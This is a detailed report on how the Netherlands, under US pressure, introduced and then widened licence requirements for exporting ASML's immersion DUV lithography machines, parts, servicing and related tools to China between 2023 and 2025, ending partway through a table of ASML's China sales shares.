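# Dutch export controls on ASML's DUV lithography machines for China, 2023–2025

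## The machines and the January 2023 understanding

Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required a government licence to export advanced immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns of computer chips. Nearly all of them come from one Dutch company, ASML of Veldhoven. The requirement also covers parts, software and know-how that keep the machines running, and the government has since widened it. It does not mention any country, but it mainly affects China, whose chipmakers cannot obtain ASML's more advanced extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The government decides on each application separately, so the requirement is not a general ban. It resulted from several years of US pressure and a January 2023 agreement between the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. None of the three governments has published the text of that agreement.

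### Lithography machines and their makers

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine, or scanner, as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. The optics shrink that pattern and focus it on a light-sensitive silicon wafer. The machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Chipmakers repeat this process for each layer.

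How fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure depends on the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest printable feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 stands for the rest of the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25. To print smaller features, engineers can shorten the wavelength, enlarge the aperture or lower k1 towards that limit.

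DUV machines use lasers with a wavelength of 248 nanometres (nm) or, in the more advanced types, 193 nm. With air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1, and the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 48 nm for 193 nm light. Immersion lithography replaces the air with a layer of water. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the company developed the technique in 2003 and reached an aperture of 1.35 with it, which lowers the theoretical minimum to about 36 nm. In practice, 193 nm machines print features down to 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb it, so EUV machines need mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Even with an aperture of 0.33, their theoretical minimum is about 10 nm.

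Machines with a limit of 38 nm can still be used to make chips of the "7 nm" class, because that label names a generation of manufacturing technology and matches no single dimension on the chip, and because chipmakers can get below the limit of a single exposure by multi-patterning. They split one dense layer among several masks and print them in turn, so that the lines of one exposure fall between the lines of another. According to Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, a single finished pattern then takes numerous masks and passes. Each pass must also line up with the one before, and small errors accumulate. EUV avoids much of this, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Because multi-patterning depends on accurate alignment, the Dutch rule made alignment accuracy one of its tests.

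TSMC of Taiwan and Intel of the United States both made commercial 7 nm products without EUV, according to *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them. TechInsights adds that production without EUV takes longer and that yields, the share of chips that work, are probably lower. A country without EUV but with unrestricted access to immersion machines could therefore still reach the 7 nm class, at a higher cost per chip. Limits on EUV alone were not enough for a government that wanted to keep China from making such chips at all.

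Very few companies sell these machines. ASML has a monopoly in EUV, and its only significant competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan. ASML sold 81 immersion machines in 2021 and Nikon sold four, according to figures from the Chinese brokerage Founder Securities cited in Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022). Canon, the other Japanese maker, sells older types. China's leading maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had nothing comparable when the controls took shape. In March 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged SMEE's DUV scanners more than fifteen years behind the state of the art. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* also puts the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the 2019 lithography machine market at over 99 percent. The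 United States dominates several other kinds of chipmaking equipment, but it had to ask its allies to restrict lithography machines.

### US pressure from EUV to DUV

The United States first tried to restrict sales of EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer, and US officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law let them require a licence for a foreign product if American components made up more than 25 percent of its value, but a US audit found that the machine fell short of that threshold, so they had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Citing unnamed sources, Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* that the US campaign included at least four rounds of talks, a personal appeal by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to the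 Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019, and an intelligence report that White House officials gave Rutte that July.

The firmer evidence comes from a public Dutch database of licences, which shows that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and that no new one followed in the eight weeks a renewal normally takes. The Dutch foreign ministry refused to discuss the case, but the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, acknowledged US pressure in January 2020. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) quotes him as telling the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, "We have made it very clear to the Dutch."

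The Netherlands has withheld licences to export EUV machines to China since 2019. It needed no new law because the machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. Immersion DUV machines were not on that list, so ASML could ship them without a licence.

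As early as 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse licences for both EUV and immersion machines by default. The commission wanted to slow Chinese production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips and to constrain production at 16 nm and below, the range the commission thought most useful for AI. It also hoped to limit Chinese firms' ability to repair or replace equipment they already had.

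In July 2022 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that US officials were asking the Dutch to stop some DUV sales and were mainly concerned about immersion machines. The sources said the subject had come up when Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves visited the Netherlands around the start of June. Neither government would comment. Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, then asked the cabinet whether Graves had made the request. The foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied on 8 November that she could not reveal the content of a confidential conversation (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). Her reply implies that the conversation took place but does not confirm the request. She did confirm regular talks with the United States about chip technology, at both political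 and official level. When Dassen asked whether she allowed for economic motives behind the proposed ban, she answered yes.

By then the United States had acted alone. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The agency justified the new rules by citing China's use of advanced chips and supercomputers for designing weapons, including nuclear weapons, for military decision-making and for surveillance. The chipmaking rules targeted logic chips at 16 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers. American firms now needed a licence to send China certain equipment for making such chips, and could expect a refusal if the factory was Chinese-owned. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help with advanced chip production in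 China, even if they were only servicing a foreign machine.

The rules were narrower for foreign companies. In the New York Times article *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, Swanson (2023) explained that the United States claimed authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology, but that this claim did not extend to the machines that make chips. PBS's *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine* reported ASML's initial assessment that nothing had changed for lithography machines it shipped from the Netherlands. In WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, the trade lawyer Clete Willems recalled that some Dutch and Japanese companies had said early on that the American rule would help their business in China.

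The possibility of Dutch or Japanese help for China was a serious weakness in the American plan. The think tank CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with such help. It therefore inferred that, in the talks that followed, the US wanted its allies not to replace the American suppliers and to withhold their own advanced lithography machines.

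Schreinemacher described the Dutch position in a letter to parliament on 1 December 2022, which is part of the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), the lower house's file on arms-export policy. She wrote that the American rules affected Dutch firms indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. She also set out a framework for chip technology that the cabinet had adopted in December 2020, almost two years before the American rules. Its three goals are to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The framework's early date gives some support to the cabinet's position that it weighed these exports for itself, but does not show that the cabinet would have chosen to control DUV machines without American urging. In January 2025 a later prime minister,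 Dick Schoof, said openly that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

### The Washington talks

Reports of a deal appeared more than six weeks before the January meeting. On 12 December 2022 unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to tighten their controls and would announce measures within weeks. TechNode's *Japan and Netherlands to join US chip sanctions on China* (2022) relayed the report. Two members of the coalition party D66 asked the cabinet whether it was true. Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues' *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)* (2022) records the cabinet's reply of 20 December that talks with partner countries were confidential and that no change of policy was at issue "at this moment". The reply ruled out a new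 policy on that date but did not deny that an agreement was in the making.

In January 2023 President Joe Biden received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and then Rutte. Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator, Kurt Campbell, publicly called the talks with Kishida on chip controls "very productive" (Dawn, *Biden, Japanese PM Kishida held 'very productive' talks on China export controls*, 2023). Later that month, Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington for talks led by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, which ended on 27 January.

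Official statements about that meeting gave few details. John Kirby, spokesman for the National Security Council, confirmed who was leading the talks and said the "safety and security of emerging technologies" was on the agenda. According to Radio Free Asia's *Japanese and Dutch officials in US to discuss chips*, he left it to the two allies to describe the discussions and declined to say whether there was a deal.

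All the more specific details came from anonymous sources. They told Bloomberg, for *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), that the three governments had agreed, that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion machines, and that Japan would set similar limits for Nikon. One of Swanson's sources also described at least some restrictions on DUV. A person familiar with the agreement confirmed its existence to Durbin and Madhani (2023) for their Associated Press report, *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*. ASML said that Sunday that it knew no details. These accounts agree with one another and with what the Dutch government did afterwards, so there was almost certainly an agreement, but its exact terms are less certain.

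Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a more accurate word than "deal" because details remained open. No public document shows which machines the three governments discussed, what timetable they set, or whether the Dutch and Japanese received anything in return. CSIS tried to infer the terms from American rules and Dutch law, and concluded that the restrictions most likely started at immersion lithography. It also warned that a government could decide to refuse most export licence applications without changing its regulations, and that the public might never learn of such a decision.

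On the day the talks ended, Rutte said the subject was so sensitive that the government communicated about it only "in a very limited way", and he doubted that any result would be very visible. He did not say why it was so sensitive. The likely reason, according to CSIS, is that the parties hoped to give China less cause to retaliate. Officials did brief Dutch members of parliament confidentially on 8 December 2022 and 8 March 2023, according to a later written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2023).

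### The letter of 8 March 2023

On the day of the second briefing, Schreinemacher made the Dutch plan public in a three-page letter (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She announced licence requirements for "very specific" technologies in which the Netherlands held a unique and leading position. She gave two examples: the most advanced immersion DUV lithography, and deposition, in which machines lay thin films of material on the wafer. The cabinet had selected the technologies as precisely as possible, or "surgically", she wrote, to avoid needlessly disrupting supply chains.

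She based the decision on national and international security, citing technological developments and the geopolitical context. She repeated the three goals of the 2020 framework with small changes and dropped the reference to Western standards. She described the January talks only as conversations with "international partners" that had also shown the need for extra measures.

Schreinemacher preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because controls work best when many countries apply them. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. She thought agreement was unlikely but promised to submit proposals anyway. Meanwhile, the cabinet would draw up a national control list by ministerial order, which EU law allows member states to do for reasons of public security or human rights. This was quicker because it needed neither Russian consent nor a unanimous EU decision. However,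 other member states would have to choose to copy the Dutch requirement under a new provision of the EU regulation on dual-use goods. None had ever used that provision, and Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few had such equipment to export.

The letter does not mention China, the United States or Japan. The only foreign state Schreinemacher named was Russia, as a possible obstacle at Wassenaar. Derk Jan Eppink of the right-wing party JA21 asked her why she had left China out. She answered on 11 April that Dutch export-control policy is country-neutral, meaning that it singles out no destination (Eppink and Schreinemacher, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, 2023). This describes the legal form accurately but does not settle whom the measure was for, and every press account of the January talks had presented China as the target.

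At the end of March 2023, Japan's trade ministry announced similar licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including lithography equipment, with effect from July. Like the Dutch rule, the Japanese rule names no target country, but it covers more stages of chip production because Japanese firms supply a wider range of machines.

In March, it was unclear in the Netherlands what "most advanced" meant, even to ASML. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published on the same day as the letter, ASML took the phrase to mean its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models, which would exempt older ones from the requirement. The legal definition would come in the ministerial order, which Schreinemacher hoped to publish before the summer.

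## How the Dutch licence rule works and how it grew

On 23 June 2023, Schreinemacher issued an order that legally defined "most advanced". The order, published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), has seven short articles, a technical annex and an explanatory note. It took effect on 1 September 2023. The annex determines which equipment needs a licence, and ministers replaced it three times between then and November 2025.

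### What the order requires

Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, lists the goods that need an export licence throughout the Union. In 2023 the list did not include immersion DUV machines, so Schreinemacher used Article 9, which allows national control lists. Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree gives that power to the foreign trade minister, so she needed no new act of parliament.

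The minister justified the rule on grounds of public security. According to the explanatory note, chips with an advanced architecture can make a crucial contribution to certain military applications and can help develop weapons of mass destruction. The ministry therefore wanted to check who would use a machine, and for what, before it left the country. The ministry also cited other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, without describing them.

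Article 2 prohibits exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The list also covers specially designed parts, and the software and technical know-how for developing, making or using a listed machine. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so ASML can send a machine from Veldhoven to a factory in Germany without a licence, but needs one to send it to Taiwan, the United States or China. The Dutch government called the measure "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

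The exporter applies to the head of Dutch customs for a licence. The application must give the exporter's name and address, the destination and any final destination beyond it, and the names and addresses of the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications or a statement of end use.

The order contains no criteria for granting or refusing a licence, so it could support a lenient policy or, as CSIS had warned, the quiet refusal of most applications. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, mainly to ensure that the machine reaches its stated destination and is used for its stated purpose.

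Under Article 5 the minister can withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied wrong or incomplete information or broke the conditions. The minister can also withdraw one for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. The government used this power within months. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had recently revoked part of a licence for 2023 shipments of two of its newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). The decision affected a small number of customers in China. ASML did not give the government's reason.

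The ministry expected 24 licence applications when the order took effect and 20 a year after that. It estimated that companies would pay €188,000 to €334,000 at first, then €20,000 to €54,000 a year. These forecasts cover everything in the order, including the deposition equipment made by other Dutch firms. They give little idea of how many machines the ministry expected to control, because one application can cover more than one machine. This could explain why the number of applications looks low beside ASML's yearly sales of immersion machines. EU law allows global licences that cover several customers or countries, and the licence that the government partly revoked covered two models and more than one customer.

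### The resolution and alignment tests

A DUV machine needs a licence under the 2023 order if it meets all of these conditions:

- its light has a wavelength of 193 nm or more;
- its minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) is 45 nm or less;
- its maximum dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) is 1.50 nm or less.

A separate clause covered machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. It had little effect on ASML's sales to China because EUV machines were already subject to export controls.

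The MRF is the Rayleigh criterion with the process factor fixed at its theoretical minimum of 0.25:

MRF = wavelength × 0.25 / numerical aperture

For an immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, the formula gives 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, well within the 45 nm limit. A dry machine with the same wavelength and an aperture of 0.93 comes out at 51.9 nm and needs no licence. At 193 nm, a machine needs an aperture of at least 1.07 to reach the limit, which no dry machine can have. ASML's early immersion model, the XT:1700i, raised the aperture from 0.93 to 1.2, according to *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005), which was enough to reach it. A machine with 248 nm light and an aperture of 1.35 would come out at 45.9 nm, just outside the limit.

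Because the rule fixes the factor at 0.25, the result depends only on the machine. A chipmaker running an undemanding process with a factor of, say, 0.35 could print features no smaller than about 50 nm on the same immersion machine. If the rule used each chipmaker's own factor, the machine would need a licence for some customers and not for others.

The MRF test separates immersion machines from dry ones but does not distinguish between ASML's main immersion models. The *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* both have a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a production resolution of 38 nm. Whether these machines need a licence therefore depends on their alignment accuracy.

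Dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on one that it printed earlier. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer, and "dedicated" means that both exposures use the same chuck. According to René Raaijmakers of the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, ASML tests this by printing a grid of 49 marks in one exposure field and another set in the next layer. An alignment sensor then compares their positions to map the error at each point. Alignment between two machines is usually worse. The 1980Di, for example, has a specified error of at most 1.6 nm on a single machine, but 2.5 nm when measured against a reference wafer.

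The limit of 1.50 nm falls between the overlay errors of two successive ASML models. The 1980Di, a version of the 1980i, has an error of 1.6 nm. Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* gives 1.4 nm for the next model, the NXT:2000i, and 1 nm for the later NXT:2050i. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 0.9 nm for the NXT:2100i, which followed the NXT:2050i. The order therefore confirmed ASML's reading of the March letter, that the controls would start at the NXT:2000i.

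Because the difference is only 0.1 nm, it matters how DCO is measured. When it launched the 1980Di, ASML (2015) reported a demonstrated DCO of 1.2 nm, which would have put the machine within the limit. But the order refers to a machine's *maximum* DCO, which most naturally means the guaranteed specification, not the best result a machine has achieved. ASML and the Dutch government treated the 1980i on that basis, so it did not need a licence in 2023. A machine outside the 2023 limit could therefore, in practice, align patterns as well as some machines inside it.

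### American licences and the Dutch extension of 2024

The order has had four versions. The table shows how its treatment of immersion machines changed, with the ministry's forecasts.

| In force from | Immersion DUV machines on the Dutch list | Other main changes | Expected applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | DCO up to 1.50 nm | Original order, also covering some deposition equipment | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
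| 7 September 2024 | DCO up to 2.40 nm | New classification codes | 9 more at first, then 5 more a year |
| 1 April 2025 | DCO up to 2.40 nm | Measuring and inspection tools, throughput upgrades, software for DUV masks | No forecast |
| 15 November 2025 | DCO above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Machines with DCO up to 1.50 nm move to the EU list | No forecast |

The 1970i and 1980i stayed off the Dutch list for a year, but in October 2023 the United States claimed control over some of their sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the American rules of the previous year. A 25 percent threshold for controlled American content had kept Washington from blocking the EUV sale of 2018 by itself. The new rule removed that threshold in certain cases for less advanced DUV machines, so any amount of such content was enough to bring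 a sale under American control.

The provision, section 734.4(a)(3) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, applies when the buyer will use the machine to develop or produce advanced logic chips, unless the country that first exported the machine has that type of equipment on an export control list. The Dutch list stopped at a DCO of 1.50 nm, so the exception did not cover the 1970i and 1980i, and ASML needed an American licence to ship them from the Netherlands to a factory making advanced logic chips. After discussions with the US government, ASML said the restriction affected "a limited number of advanced production facilities".

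On 6 September 2024 Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, extended the Dutch licence requirement to machines with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The wavelength and MRF tests stayed the same, and licences already granted remained valid. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) took effect the next day, whereas companies had had two months to prepare for the original order. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), Klever said technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting these machines, "especially in the current geopolitical context". She did not mention the American rule in her published reasons.

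The same day, ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licences for the 1970i and 1980i. It cited the American provision 734.4(a)(3), which no longer applied because the new Dutch entry satisfied its exception. ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances. A Reuters report carried by XM, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, described the Dutch decision as a practical move that should ease some tension between the governments.

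The change was fairly described as "technical" for factories making advanced logic chips, where one licensing authority replaced another. It went further for other buyers, because the American provision depended on what the buyer would make, while the Dutch requirement applies to every buyer outside the EU. ASML could previously have sold a 1980i to a Chinese factory making older kinds of chip without a licence under either rule, but now needed Dutch permission. The ministry expected only nine additional applications at first and five a year afterwards, at an annual cost to companies of €15,000 to €25,000.

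ASML's announcement implies that the 1970i has a maximum DCO above 1.50 nm and at or below 2.40 nm, since the extension brought it under Dutch control. The upper limit is again close to a product specification. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists an older immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 and a DCO of up to 2.5 nm, so it falls just outside the extended rule.

### The American rules of December 2024

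On 2 December 2024 the United States again widened its claim to control foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced two rules for machines made abroad with American technology. One applies to advanced equipment going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the other to a wider range of equipment for particular companies on the Entity List, an American blacklist. Even a machine designed without American technology can fall under the rules if it contains a chip made with American tools. The bureau considered such tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rules might apply. On that basis practically every modern lithography machine would be subject to American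 control.

Exports from the Netherlands were largely exempt from the US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose exports do not need a licence under the rule for advanced equipment, provided the exporter does not have its headquarters or parent company in China or another embargoed country. Exports from the 33 countries are also generally exempt from the rule for blacklisted companies. The bureau explained that these countries' governments belong to multilateral export-control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment themselves.

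The exemption depends partly on where a shipment starts. A Dutch company can still need an American licence to supply a blacklisted Chinese factory with certain less advanced equipment from a third country outside a specified group of US partners. It can also need one to transfer such equipment to a new user within China. This equipment includes machines of the 1980i's class and upgrades that make DUV machines more productive. The December rules left the September arrangement intact, because 734.4(a)(3) remained in force for direct exports from the Netherlands, along with its exception for countries that have their own controls on the machines.

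### Tools, upgrades and software in 2025

Six weeks later, Klever widened the Dutch list to include equipment and software that help chipmakers get more out of DUV machines, as well as several kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment. The Staatscourant published the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) on 15 January, and it took effect on 1 April 2025.

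Two types of measuring tool now needed a licence. Inspection systems need one if they can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers at least 300 mm across and use one of several specified light or electron-beam technologies. The order also covers systems that measure alignment or focus after a layer has received its pattern, if they measure alignment to within 0.5 nm and either fit into the equipment that coats and develops wafers or switch wavelengths within 25 milliseconds. Chipmakers feed such measurements back to the lithography machine to correct later exposures, which is particularly useful in multi-patterning.

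Another new entry covers equipment designed to raise a controlled DUV machine's hourly wafer output by 1 percent or more, over any period. Multi-patterning uses a lot of machine time, and a chipmaker that cannot buy more machines can partly compensate by making its existing ones faster. The order already covered specially designed parts and the software needed to use a controlled machine, which also gave the government some control over servicing.

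The extension to computational lithography concerns software that predicts how a pattern will print and adjusts the mask design to compensate. The Dutch entry covers software for producing patterns on any DUV mask, with no MRF or DCO threshold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, such software can bring the smallest DUV features below 40 nm and make multi-patterning easier.

The bureau had introduced American controls on all these items in December, with the same thresholds of 21 nm for inspection, 0.5 nm for alignment measurement and 25 milliseconds for switching wavelengths. Klever's ministry attributed the update to "the latest technological insights" and did not mention the United States. So many figures match that the two governments almost certainly coordinated their lists or one copied from the other. The publication dates alone do not show who proposed the thresholds.

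This time the ministry published no forecast of licence applications. It expected a smaller administrative burden than from the earlier changes, even though the list of equipment was much longer. Another article also based the order on the Strategic Services Act, to match how Dutch law divides controls on goods and services.

### The move to the EU control list

The most advanced immersion machines came under EU-wide control on 15 November 2025. The European Commission had adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September, updating Annex I to include DUV machines with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less. The Dutch government removed these machines from its own list through the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The gazette did not publish this amendment until 24 November, so the government backdated it to 15 November.

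The immediate effect on ASML was administrative. Dutch customs replaced existing licences for these machines with licences under the EU regulation, keeping their remaining duration and value. The Netherlands still decides on ASML's applications, because EU countries share a control list but national authorities handle licensing. The more important effect was that every member state now had to require a licence to export the most advanced immersion machines outside the EU. In 2023, Schreinemacher had doubted that many would copy the Dutch requirement voluntarily.

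Machines with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm stayed under Dutch control alone, as did the measuring tools, the throughput upgrades and the software for DUV masks. The NXT:2000i was therefore on the EU list, but an upgrade to make it faster needed a licence only under the Dutch order. By contrast, the government could completely withdraw a separate Dutch order on other sensitive technologies, because the Commission had put everything in it on the EU list. Klever had introduced that order partly to keep competition fair as other countries adopted similar controls (Klever, 2024, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*).

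The remaining Dutch entry for the 1970i and 1980i also matters under American law, because the exception in 734.4(a)(3) lasts only while the exporting country has these machines on an export control list. If the Netherlands removed them without an equivalent EU entry, ASML would again need American licences to ship them to factories making advanced logic chips.

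## Servicing, deliveries and the effect on Chinese chipmaking

Chinese factories already owned many immersion machines when the Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023, and they have bought many more since. The order also affects the machines they already own, because ASML needs a licence to send many of the parts, software updates and instructions that keep them working.

### Why an installed machine depends on ASML

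Lithography machines are useful only while they stay accurate, so they need constant measurement and correction. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, writes in *Financial performance*, part of the company's 2025 annual report, that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge implications for work at nanometre accuracy. The machines also need spare parts and engineers who know them well. With that support they can last for decades. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's total sales.

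A factory that lost this support could keep running for a while. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. The time probably varies widely, because makers of simple chips can tolerate errors that would ruin a multi-patterned layer. ASML lists among its business risks that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other firms. A chipmaker with several machines could also dismantle one for parts.

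The Dutch order restricts servicing by requiring licences for specially designed parts, software and technical know-how. ASML needs a licence to send a software update for an NXT:2000i in China, even if it sold the machine years before the order existed. Standard parts that also fit other equipment would not normally need one. The September 2024 extension added servicing of the 1970i and 1980i. US rules from October 2022 also require ASML staff who are US citizens or residents to have an American licence to help advanced Chinese factories.

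### The dispute over service licences

In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive chipmaking equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the controls, according to press reports that Lim (2024) cites in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, and a delegation were due to visit the following week.

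On 29 August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply spare parts when they expired at the end of the year. According to *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024), Washington had reportedly threatened to stop the servicing on its own, using its rules on foreign products made with American technology. US equipment makers were already unable to service their most advanced machines in China. Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch govt to stop ASML from maintaining lithography gear* summarised the Bloomberg report more cautiously, describing Prime Minister Dick Schoof as "unlikely" to renew "certain" licences, which leaves room for a partial renewal.

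Eight days later, Klever extended the order to the 1970i and 1980i, and it was unclear whether separate limits on servicing would follow. The foreign ministry indicated to Reuters on 10 September that it was not planning any. It said the existing requirement covered spare parts and software updates for listed machines, including those ASML had already sold (AJOT, 2024).

Laurens Dassen, the Volt MP (not ASML's Roger Dassen), asked Klever whether the government meant to let the spare-parts licences lapse. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024) records her answer of 4 October. She wrote that a licence requirement does not mean that the government stops granting licences, and that officials judge the risk of undesirable use for each application by looking at the goods, the stated purpose and the user. She said that security interests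 are decisive and that the precise economic consequences of a particular licensing decision play no part. She would not discuss her talks with foreign partners. Her answer neither confirmed nor denied the Bloomberg report, and it did not rule out refusing every application from an advanced Chinese factory.

ASML continued servicing machines in China after the end of 2024. In 2025 it said that it would keep doing so and would expand its existing maintenance centre in Beijing instead of building a new one, according to Pandaily's *ASML*. The company's 2025 annual report lists no new limit on servicing among the year's main changes in export controls. In late 2026 members of the US Congress were still trying to ban this work, which suggests that it had not ended.

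ASML's sales figures also suggest that servicing continued. China accounted for 36.1 percent of its total sales in 2024, or about €10.2 billion. Machines made up €8.9 billion of that, according to Counterpoint Research's *ASML's 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025*, which leaves about €1.3 billion for servicing and upgrades. The same subtraction for 2025 gives about €1.4 billion. A general halt would have reduced this revenue sharply. But the revenue includes work on older machines that need no licence, so a refusal that affected only the best immersion models at a few factories might not show up. It therefore remains unclear whether the government renewed all or only some of the licences that Bloomberg described, or attached new conditions.

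### Deliveries before and after the end of 2023

For new machines, the practical cut-off was the end of 2023. ASML had told Chinese customers not to expect licences for its most advanced immersion models from 1 January 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint (2024). DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) reports that the Dutch broadcaster NOS described that date as the start of a formal ban. However, the order contains no ban, so the date more likely reflects how the government intended to decide on applications. CSIS had warned of this kind of quiet tightening.

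The Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which stopped some deliveries planned for 2023. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl, which also cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under US pressure. ASML did not say how many machines were involved, but expected no material effect on its results. The number was probably small, since ten machines would have been worth up to €900 million, about 3 percent of the €27.6 billion in sales that ASML (2023) reported for the year.

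Later that month, ASML expected the export restrictions to reduce its Chinese sales by 10 to 15 percent in 2024, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024). Instead, its sales of machines to China rose by 40 percent. Sales might have risen even more without the restrictions, but customers already wanted more DUV machines than ASML could deliver, particularly in China, according to its *2024 Strategic report section*. If one Chinese factory could not get a licence, others were waiting for machines that ASML was free to sell.

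### China's share of ASML's sales

China's share of ASML's sales is commonly measured against either system sales, which cover machines, including measuring and inspection tools, or total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades. News reports often confuse the two. For example, the 33 percent of 2025 "revenue" that IO+ attributes to China is China's share of system sales.

| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
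|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | – |
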